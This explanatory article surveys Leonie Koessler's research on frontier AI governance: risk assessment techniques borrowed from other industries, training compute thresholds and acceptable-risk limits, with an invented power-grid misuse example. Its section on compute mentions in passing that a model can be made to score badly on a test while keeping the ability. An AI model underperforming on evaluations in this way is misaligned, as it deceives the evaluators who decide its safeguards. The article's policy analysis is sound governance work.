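# Leonie Koessler on risk thresholds and risk assessment for frontier AI

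## Leonie Koessler and the risk assessment techniques of other industries

Leonie Koessler is a lawyer by training who works on how companies and regulators should judge the risks of the most capable AI systems. She studied law at Humboldt University Berlin, passed the German First Law Examination and holds a Master of Laws from King's College London. She worked for the German government, monitoring how state agencies carried out federal laws, before joining the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation where she held a winter fellowship in 2023. In November 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Leonie Koessler* described her as a predoctoral researcher there, a research scholar at GovAI and a research affiliate at the Institute for Law & AI. By 26 November 2026 GovAI's *Team* page no longer listed her, so her present post is uncertain.

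Koessler's papers, all written with colleagues, concern frontier AI, which means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones at a given time. In this field, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. International standards divide risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. An organisation first identifies what could go wrong and where it would start. It then analyses how causes lead to harm and how likely that is. Finally, it evaluates whether it can accept the risk or must act on it. Most leading AI companies now describe this work in a safety framework, a published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks across all their frontier models.

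Much of the debate is about where to set thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model) above which extra duties apply. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs added safety measures. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept.

### Choosing ten techniques from more than a hundred

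In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, written when AI companies had hardly any safety frameworks, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for techniques from other industries that AI companies could adopt with little change. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or outdo people at most kinds of mental work, and the companies in the title are those trying to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Schuett now goes by the name Jonas Freund and, according to GovAI's *Jonas Freund*, leads the centre's risk management team. The two focused on catastrophic risks, by which they loosely meant harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. They proposed no new techniques and conceded that a risk manager in aviation would find the whole list obvious, but they worried that AI companies might not know it.

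They started from the 2019 edition of IEC 31010, an international standard that catalogues risk assessment techniques. They added techniques from guidelines, textbooks and risk experts in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. The last three are safety-critical industries, in which failures can kill people or cause great damage. They found more than 100 techniques, though the standard already contained most of the popular ones.

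The authors then used four criteria to shorten the list. They excluded techniques that deal only with harm to the business itself, since a catastrophe would harm society. They also excluded techniques that neglect rare but extreme events. One of these was value at risk, which measures how much money a portfolio could lose in normal market conditions. They dropped techniques for keeping people reliable at routine tasks because they knew of no routine task at an AI company that could cause a catastrophe if done badly. They also dropped many techniques for predicting hardware failure. They called these last two exclusions provisional and said companies should reconsider the techniques if employees come to routinely oversee dangerous AI systems or if AI becomes part of critical infrastructure.

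Of the remaining techniques, Koessler and Schuett preferred those that can handle complicated interactions between events, combine the views of different kinds of people, and help people think about the future. They leaned towards qualitative techniques because nobody has data on how often AI causes catastrophes, but they thought companies should at least try to estimate the risks numerically.

| Stage | Technique | What it does | Recommendation |
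|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Builds several possible futures, often from a few driving forces, and searches each for risks | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes by repeatedly asking "why?" | Recommended |
| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into categories so that gaps stand out | Strongly recommended |
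| Analysis | Causal mapping | Links events with arrows of influence, including feedback loops | Recommended |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collects separate expert forecasts, circulates the reasons anonymously and lets the experts revise | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Combines expert estimates of how likely each event is, alone and given each of the others | Encouraged |
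| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Sets out the causes and consequences of one event, with the controls on either side | Recommended |
| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis | Maps who and what controls a system, then looks for ways the controls could fail to have their effect | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Put standard questions to staff before frequent decisions | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Rank risks by consequence and likelihood | Strongly recommended |

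The grades partly reflect how much effort each technique takes. Cross-impact analysis can take months, and system-theoretic process analysis is hard to learn, so the authors suggest that a company begin with bow ties and save the harder method for complex issues. They ran no trials at an AI company, so their recommendations rest on each technique's record in other industries and their own judgement of how well it would suit AI.

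The selection is also less clear-cut than the criteria suggest. Koessler and Schuett left out fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes through and/or logic, and event trees, which run forward from a first event to its possible outcomes. They argued that both may be too simple for AI because they reduce complex technical, economic and political causes to a linear sequence of yes-or-no events. Yet they included the fishbone method, which is close to a fault tree, and the bow tie, which is in effect a fault tree joined to an event tree. They acknowledge the similarity and defend the two techniques because these add something, such as the attention to controls, but they also count simplicity as a major weakness of both.

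### One case through four techniques

Suppose a company is planning a new model and fears that criminals could use it to attack a power grid. This example is invented and does not come from the paper, but the techniques should help assess this sort of misuse.

The first technique is the fishbone method. Staff draw a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton and write an unwanted event at the head, such as a gang blacking out a region with the model's help. Each bone is a category of cause, perhaps the model's abilities, the company's safeguards, its staff, the users or the grid. Along each bone, staff keep asking how that could happen. On the safeguards bone, they might find that the model gives help it should refuse because testers never tried requests of that kind. The testers never tried them because none of them knew how a grid operator works, and none of them knew because the company hires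 its testers from software firms. Testing the model alone would not have revealed that hiring practice as a cause.

A fishbone diagram puts causes in separate categories and traces them in straight chains, so it can't show feedback loops. For example, a rival's launch may hurry a company into cutting short both its testing and its security work, and the company's own hurried launch may then push the rival to go faster still. If the people drawing the diagram leave out a category, they also miss every cause in it, and a group of AI engineers could easily forget the power grid. Koessler and Schuett add that when people have already thought about a problem for a long time, asking them "why?" may only collect what they already believe.

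The company can use the Delphi technique to judge likelihood. It asks a panel a precise question, such as how likely it is that, within a year of release, criminals will use this model to cut power to a city for more than a day. The panel might include grid engineers, police investigators, AI researchers and forecasters with a good track record. Each member answers alone and gives reasons. The company circulates the answers without names, the members revise theirs, and the process repeats until the panel agrees or its answers stop changing, usually after two to four rounds. The technique is useful mainly because members share their reasons. For example, a grid engineer may know that operators can restore supply by hand within hours, which the AI researchers may never have heard.

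The danger is that people can mistake agreement among experts for knowledge. Koessler and Schuett cite a 1999 work by Rowe and Wright, which found that for known quantities and near-term forecasts, the technique was usually more accurate than either an average of individual judgements or an unstructured group discussion. They found only one study of its long-range accuracy, in which a panel forecast the future of the American mental health profession over 30 years and was right about 14 of 18 scenarios. That is a decent record, but it is a poor guide to how well experts can forecast a kind of attack that has never happened. Outside experts also need confidential facts about the model, and a company may refuse to share the most sensitive ones even under a non-disclosure agreement. Still, companies already had some experience with forecasting in 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it asked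 professional forecasters how the timing of the launch would affect competition.

Bow tie analysis focuses on the controls that could prevent an event or limit its harm. The team writes the event, "a gang obtains working help from the model", in the knot at the centre. Its causes go on the left: the gang gets the model to drop its refusals, takes over a legitimate customer's account, or steals a copy of the model. Beside each cause the team writes a preventive control, such as training the model to refuse, identity checks, or security around the model's files. The consequences go on the right, including a blackout and hospitals without power, with reactive controls such as automatic alerts, suspension of accounts, a warning to the grid operator, and the operator's own plans for restoring supply. A team that fills in the right-hand side honestly may discover that the grid operator holds most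 of the controls there, and that nobody at the company knows whom to call.

A bow tie diagram can still make a system look safer than it is, because it shows each control as a separate barrier. If a gang runs a stolen copy of the model on its own machines, identity checks, alerts and account suspensions all fail together, so half a dozen barriers on the diagram may provide no more protection than one. Koessler and Schuett point out more generally that the technique ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls. They also warn companies to guard the finished diagram, since an attacker could use it as a list of weak points.

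The last step is the risk matrix, a grid with a scale of consequence on one side and a scale of likelihood on the other, typically with three to five levels each. The team might rate the blackout "catastrophic" for consequence and "remote" for likelihood. Managers can then compare it with different kinds of risk, such as fraud or a leak of customer data, and attach rules to the cells, such as a rule that the company must always treat a risk in the worst corner.

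In a risk matrix, the wording of a risk can change its rank. A single entry, "criminals attack a grid", may land in a cell that requires action. If someone splits it into attacks by extortion gangs, political extremists and lone hackers, each entry has a lower likelihood and may land in a milder cell, although the overall danger hasn't changed. Managers also can't add up the ranks, because the steps between levels may not be equal. For catastrophic risks, the authors suggest giving consequence more weight than likelihood. Where likelihood is too uncertain to rank, they suggest replacing it with vulnerability, a rating of how exposed a system is, which a company can base largely on the controls in its bow tie.

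Errors also carry over from one technique to the next. A cause that nobody put on the fishbone may never reach the bow tie, and the matrix uses whatever number the panel settled on. The matrix also depends on how much risk the company is prepared to accept. Koessler and Schuett assumed that the company had already decided this, and listed the matter among the topics for further research.

### Timing, and what the techniques cannot do

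In 2023 the companies' own assessments centred on the weeks and months before release. Koessler and Schuett wanted companies to start before training, and to assess risks again before smaller training runs, before the final large one, before fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and even before testing the model for dangerous abilities. In a survey that Schuett and other colleagues ran that year among 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that companies should assess risks before deployment, and 94% agreed that they should do so before training. Before training, the company in the power-grid case could still change the data or postpone the run, while before release it would have a model to test and could decide who gets access and under what safeguards.

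The authors thought that no event calls for one particular technique, and that a company facing a new and uncertain problem should use several at once. They also thought that assessing risks might be easier and cheaper than acting on the results, so they asked companies to set up structures that tie the results to decisions.

They wrote that the techniques are "by no means sufficient" for catastrophic risks from AI. They said companies also need methods made for AI, above all tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, which they had deliberately left out of their review.

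### How the borrowing has fared since

Three years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explained in more detail why the older methods transfer badly. The paper drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. It describes a risk model as a map of the steps by which a cause could lead to harm, ideally with numbers attached. The classic example is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts broke a nuclear accident down into smaller events, assigned each a probability and combined the results. The paper argues that such methods have "limited utility" for frontier AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but nobody can write such a list in advance for a general-purpose model, because it works in open-ended settings, its errors can be hard to spot and its reasoning is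 opaque. In the grid case, the company would have to anticipate what every user might try.

This criticism is less damaging to the 2023 paper because Koessler and Schuett had already passed over fault trees and event trees for a closely related reason. It does apply to the fishbone and bow tie methods, which share the same basic structure. It also makes the output of a Delphi panel seem less reliable, since Jackson and colleagues count the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to quantitative models.

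In 2023 Koessler and Schuett left out Bayesian networks, which compute the probability of an event from the events it depends on, because they judged cross-impact analysis to be similar and better at complex interactions. That choice looks worse in hindsight. By 2026 a Bayesian network was the basis of one of the two leading proposals that Jackson and colleagues compared; the other estimates the risk of individual scenarios. Bayesian networks are attractive because a modeller can make the later stages of an attack depend on the earlier ones, and can revise the estimate when a new test result or incident comes in. The field has moved towards quantitative estimates, which the 2023 paper leaned away from, but it still borrows techniques from other industries. The workshop authors describe with approval a version of probabilistic risk assessment that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted for AI, in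 which assessors give bands of risk instead of single probabilities and write down their assumptions. All of this rests on expert judgement and a reading of the literature; nobody at the workshop tried the old techniques on a frontier model to see whether they would fail.

Older industries' risk management terms have carried over to frontier AI better than their quantitative methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its terms from an international standard and lists, for each part of the risk management process, what frontier AI makes harder and which problems remain open.

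The best evidence on whether companies have adopted the borrowed practices is an evaluation by SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which they call the peer ceiling.

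| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The ceiling is lowest for analysis and evaluation, the two stages to which seven of the ten techniques from 2023 belong. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because governance can follow precedents from other industries, while analysis for frontier AI may need methods that people are still developing. That fits what the workshop authors found, but the two sources are not independent. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-authored both, and Koessler and Schuett thanked him for his input on their paper.

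There are other reasons to read the scores carefully. The criteria come from a model framework that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues had adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. A low score therefore means that a company has not publicly committed to practices of that kind, but it does not show whether those practices would make AI safer. The evaluators checked whether commitments existed, not how good they were, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. SaferAI also had a stake in one of the results. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given that August, Campos (2025) said that his organisation had co-written the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies.

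Some of the gaps are large enough to be credible despite these doubts. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet listed, which Koessler and Schuett had proposed doing with scenario analysis and taxonomies. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which the 2023 paper had proposed for keeping assessment practices up to standard. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so if a company promises to keep the risk of an attack on a power grid acceptable, outsiders cannot check whether it has kept the promise.

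## Choosing which models to examine by their training compute

Some of the techniques in Koessler's 2023 paper take months of expert time, so nobody can apply them to every model. Someone has to choose which models deserve the effort, preferably before training is finished. Lennart Heim and Koessler, who were colleagues at GovAI, argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute was the best measure then available for making this choice. Governments had already begun to use it. A US executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU AI Act set one of 10²⁵.

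### What the number measures

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week of constant use at full speed. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, for example 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% of full speed the same run would take about 132,000 chip-weeks. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. They assumed a low rental price and counted only the final large run, excluding staff.

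They give six features that make this number useful to a regulator:

- It tracks risk, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
- It is cheap to measure. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from records of hardware use.
- It is hard to evade. With a given algorithm, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, whereas a developer can make a model score badly on a test and still keep the ability.
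- Developers can estimate it before training, early enough to tighten security before the run starts.
- Outsiders can check it, since a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or the data.
- It tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all three rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None yet has an independent technical means of checking those figures or detecting unreported training runs.

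### Why compute should only be a first filter

The argument that compute tracks risk has three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its training data, in regular patterns known as scaling laws. Lower loss usually means more ability, though some abilities seem to appear in jumps, and on a few tasks bigger models did worse. More ability usually means more risk, because criminals can do more with the model and more people come to depend on it. But risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes. A model that could help a gang black out a city is less dangerous where the grid operator can restore power by hand. Because each step is only approximate, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

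They conclude that crossing a compute threshold should trigger only duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse. The developer should notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results, together with capability thresholds and, eventually, risk thresholds, should then determine which safeguards the model needs. They also allow a few precautions from the start, such as protecting the model's files from theft, as long as the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it begins a full ecological risk assessment.

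A regulator could also replace training compute with a measure more closely related to harm. The authors graded eleven possible measures, five of which appear below. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | Yes |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | No |
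| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Yes |

The grades are the authors' own preliminary judgements. Their case for compute depends mostly on the last two columns, because a filter has to be quick and work early.

### Where to set the threshold and when to move it

In mid-2024 the most advanced models had taken between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train. The US threshold was above that frontier and probably covered no existing model. A threshold that high focuses on the few future models whose abilities are hardest to predict, but it misses any dangerous current model. The EU threshold was at the frontier and covered a handful of models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra by outside estimates. A threshold below the frontier would give a wider margin of safety, but it would burden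 many developers whose models later prove harmless.

The two laws also attached different duties to their compute thresholds. The US order required companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government, and it set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can also try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. Heim and Koessler approve of this right because it lets a provider contest the result when the threshold wrongly flags a model.

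Over time, there are reasons both to lower a threshold and to raise it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But they also let smaller developers reach that ability, so a lower threshold would burden more of them. As chips get cheaper, more developers exceed the threshold, though this doesn't make any particular model more dangerous, and a regulator that raises the threshold to limit its workload accepts more risk. The authors are more comfortable with raising it once tests have shown that the models just above it are safe, or once society has become better at handling them. They give no formula, but they wanted the US government to review its threshold at least every couple of months.

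A fixed compute threshold will fall behind the frontier unless it is raised. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶, with the number growing faster each year. The EU threshold would then be well below the frontier, although the AI Act defines the models it covers as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

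### The case against compute as a proxy

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to justify any fixed compute threshold. Cleaner data, better training methods and longer reasoning during use all make models more capable with little extra training compute. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, which has 180 billion.

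These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because they rank models by size. Developers increasingly train small models on more text, which can take a great deal of compute.

Hooker's other complaints are harder to answer. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict specific dangerous abilities, so nobody could say what a model above the threshold would be able to do. A count of operations is the same whether or not the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The rules also didn't specify how to count models made of several specialised parts, or products that chain several models together. One model had already exceeded the biology threshold six times over without posing a clearly different risk, and a developer could avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the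 total. She proposed ranking models each year on an index of several measures, including tests for specific risks, and examining the top 5 to 10%.

Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised real problems but had overlooked the purpose of a threshold and described the existing laws inaccurately. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy but argued that a first filter can be crude, that algorithms improve gradually enough for regulators to adjust, and that both laws directed officials to update the thresholds. Their table also suggests a problem with the index, which needs test results that exist only after training.

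The reply works for harmless models that the filter catches, since later tests can clear them. It is weaker for dangerous models that the filter misses, because nothing obliges anyone to test them. The AI Act partly fills this gap by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold based on other factors, such as its abilities or number of users. The US order had no similar provision.

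### Compute spent after pre-training

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the first run in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. They gave three reasons for leaving these later stages out. First, researchers had derived the scaling laws from pre-training alone. Second, the later stages usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Third, recounting compute for every fine-tuned version would burden many developers. They suggested that regulators allow for later improvements when choosing the threshold, perhaps with a buffer of about a factor of ten.

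The claim that later training is small no longer holds. Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4, roughly 10²⁶ operations. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) attributed major recent gains to larger reinforcement learning runs. The clearest case is Composer 2.5, which the coding software company Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download. Cursor's launch graphic, as described in Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, put about 85% of the total compute in Cursor's own additional training. Nobody has audited these figures, which come from companies and people who follow them, but they are so far above 14% that the conclusion doesn't depend on their precision.

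The share of training compute used for reinforcement learning may grow further. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different splits of fixed compute budgets between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For the smallest model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. That model had 20 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence of the right share for a frontier model.

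Whether regulators count all training or only pre-training now matters a good deal. Suppose a base model took 2 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train and another company's later training makes up 85% of the final total. That total is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the EU threshold, although pre-training alone is far below it.

Heim and Koessler also predicted that improvements after pre-training would not let a model match one several generations ahead that was pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Ord described how this prediction could fail. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more compute to answer each question. He added that current methods often plateau, and he thought thresholds were still worth keeping.

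The best test so far supports the prediction. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared benchmark scores with the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that models generated while answering. Generating more tokens brought diminishing returns in every period he examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. On a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. He concludes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times more compute at the time of use to match the larger one, though his token counts differ by a factor of only 14. He also reports that training models to reason improved scores on some benchmarks as much as using about ten times more training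 compute. The buffer that the authors proposed would be just large enough to cover that improvement.

There are two reasons for caution. Ruiloba Portilla did the work in a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international treaty built on compute thresholds. His main comparison also concerns compute spent on answering, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that reinforcement learning can make a model capable of tasks that no amount of extra thinking would have solved. It adds that public data on how reinforcement learning scales are thin. Composer 2.5 may be an example of such gains, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it rivals OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at coding. But coding is a single field, and outsiders can't tell how large a gap Cursor closed without knowing how much compute went into GPT-5.5.

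Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training, but that larger pre-training runs still help. Heim kept the idea of a filter in a LawAI paper with other co-authors, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which treats a compute threshold as a trigger that picks out a subset of models for regulation.

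### The law now, and regulating companies instead

President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025. The EU threshold is still 10²⁵, and the AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pre-training. To avoid endless recounting, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally give a company that modifies someone else's model a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor's reported share would be far above that. California's SB 53, a transparency law passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, both use 10²⁶. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lawmakers in Brussels and California went against the advice to count only pre-training, and they were right to do so because the use of reinforcement learning has grown.

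None of these laws sets a threshold for the compute a model uses once it is in service, though the EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to take such compute into account when they assess a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds are useful for initial screening but cannot govern what happens after training. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models that have had further training to reason at length, though he admits that this would make the rule less clear.

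Others would regulate the companies that build models instead of individual models. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that thresholds give developers one more reason to find ways of using less compute. In 2025 he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed rules that would apply to a whole company, based on something like its spending on AI research. Ord sees a further advantage in that such rules could also cover a company's internal models. The EU threshold brings oversight only when a company puts a model on the European market, so a company could make its internal models much more capable without outsiders knowing.

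Spending is also an imperfect proxy. A small company that starts from a free model, as Cursor did, could build something dangerous on a modest budget. SB 53 combines the two approaches, reserving its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. This exempts small firms from those duties, along with any well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything.

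## How much risk is acceptable

A compute threshold can pick out a model for closer examination, but someone then has to decide how much risk from that model is acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or by other factors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies that had published safety frameworks by then, all defined their thresholds by capabilities.

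In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) pointed out that nobody could tell whether those capability thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level, because no company had clearly said how much risk it would accept. They recommended that companies state a limit on risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

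### Limits in other industries

Regulators of older industries often state their limits as numbers.

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 10⁻⁴ a year, acceptable at 10⁻⁶ |
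| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 10⁻⁹ a year, acceptable at 10⁻¹¹ |

Many regulators use the same limit for one person's risk of death, one in a million a year, possibly because they copied it from each other. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people. The acceptable probability of 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a factor of 100,000, so an AI company that borrowed a limit from another industry would have a wide range to choose from.

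Part of the variation comes from how much worse a regulator considers one large accident than many small ones. The Dutch nuclear limit on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people is 10⁻⁵/N². The permitted probability therefore falls a hundredfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, from 10⁻⁵ for 10 deaths to 10⁻⁷ for 100 and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000.

The British nuclear scheme, like those in many other industries, has two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and if the risk is below the lower limit, the operator doesn't have to do anything more. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The idea goes back to a 1974 British workplace safety law. ALARP pushes firms to keep reducing risk even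 after they meet the upper limit, but critics call it vague and say it makes firms too cautious and holds back innovation.

### From a limit to a decision

The most common way to use a limit is to compare it directly with a risk estimate. Before a major decision, such as releasing a model, the company estimates the risk. If the estimate is above the limit, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again.

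A company can also use the limit earlier, to work out which abilities require which safeguards. It uses a risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and makes that level its capability threshold. Its staff can then test for the ability instead of estimating the whole risk each time. Koessler and colleagues thought that companies in 2024 mostly modelled whether an ability could cause a disaster and neglected how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, since a disaster may be unlikely if criminals lack access to the model or society has good defences.

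In the power grid example, with invented numbers, a company decides that none of its models may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack on a grid by more than 0.1 percentage points. Its risk model covers two levels of ability. At level A, a model can explain published attacks, which adds 0.05 points and is within the limit. At level B, it can plan an intrusion and write the tools for it, which adds 0.4 points, four times the limit. Safeguards that remove 80% of the added risk bring level B down to 0.08 points, so the company sets its capability threshold there and requires those safeguards for any model that reaches it.

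Under a two-limit scheme, the company might still have to reduce the risk further. Suppose the lower limit is 0.01 points, so that 0.08 falls in the ALARP range, and another safeguard would halve the remaining risk. That would prevent 0.04 points of risk, or $400,000 of expected damage a year if an attack costs $1 billion. The company would have to add the safeguard if it cost $500,000 a year, but could probably refuse if it cost $50 million.

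This conclusion depends on the estimate that level B adds 0.4 points of risk. Suppose the experts can say only that it adds between 0.05 and 2 points. With the same safeguards, the remaining risk is then between 0.01 and 0.4 points, which could be far below the limit or four times the limit. The model would need no safeguards if level B added 0.05 points, but if it added 2, the safeguards would have to remove 95% of the risk. Further tests of the model may not resolve this uncertainty if the experts disagree about how many gangs would try such an attack.

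For this reason, Koessler and her co-authors want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeds its limit might have to commission deeper tests from outsiders, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lax by its own risk estimates if the capability brings large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. This exception is generous, because a company will nearly always have some reason to distrust estimates this uncertain.

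### Drafting a limit

Anyone who sets such a limit must first decide which harms it covers. A limit on grid attacks alone should be stricter than one on all cyberattacks, because it covers a smaller share of the total risk. US authorities used to set a limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 10⁻⁴, roughly their sum. Regulators can also protect some people more than others, as US rules for oil and gas facilities do near schools, hospitals and prisons.

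The limit also needs to specify a time period and a geographic area. A twelve-month period would suit a company's yearly planning, but it would leave out harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. US nuclear regulators count people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for the risk to society. An AI company sells its services worldwide, so its limit may need to cover harm anywhere.

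It is harder to decide which harms count as caused by the model. The legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the model, but this test alone would include a huge number of cases in which the model played a small part. The authors suggest that a limit might count only direct effects, which would include harm to users and harm by criminals who use the model, but exclude the losses of workers whom AI displaces.

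Many dangers, including attacks on power grids, existed before AI. For these, the authors prefer to limit marginal risk, the increase in risk that the AI system causes. They want companies to express it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks adds far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The dispute is about whether the baseline should be a world without AI or one in which criminals already have competitors' models. Suppose those models already add 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a grid attack, the limit is 0.1 points, and criminals use whichever model helps them most. A new model that would add 0.4 points on its own adds only 0.1 when measured against the second baseline, so it passes. The next company can then measure from 0.4 and add another 0.1. After five such releases, the models together add 0.8 points, eight times the limit, although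 no company has exceeded it.

Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to do so. Some companies have since added provisions to their safety frameworks that, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. GovAI warns that standards could collapse suddenly after one company abandons them, or erode through increases in risk too small for anyone to notice.

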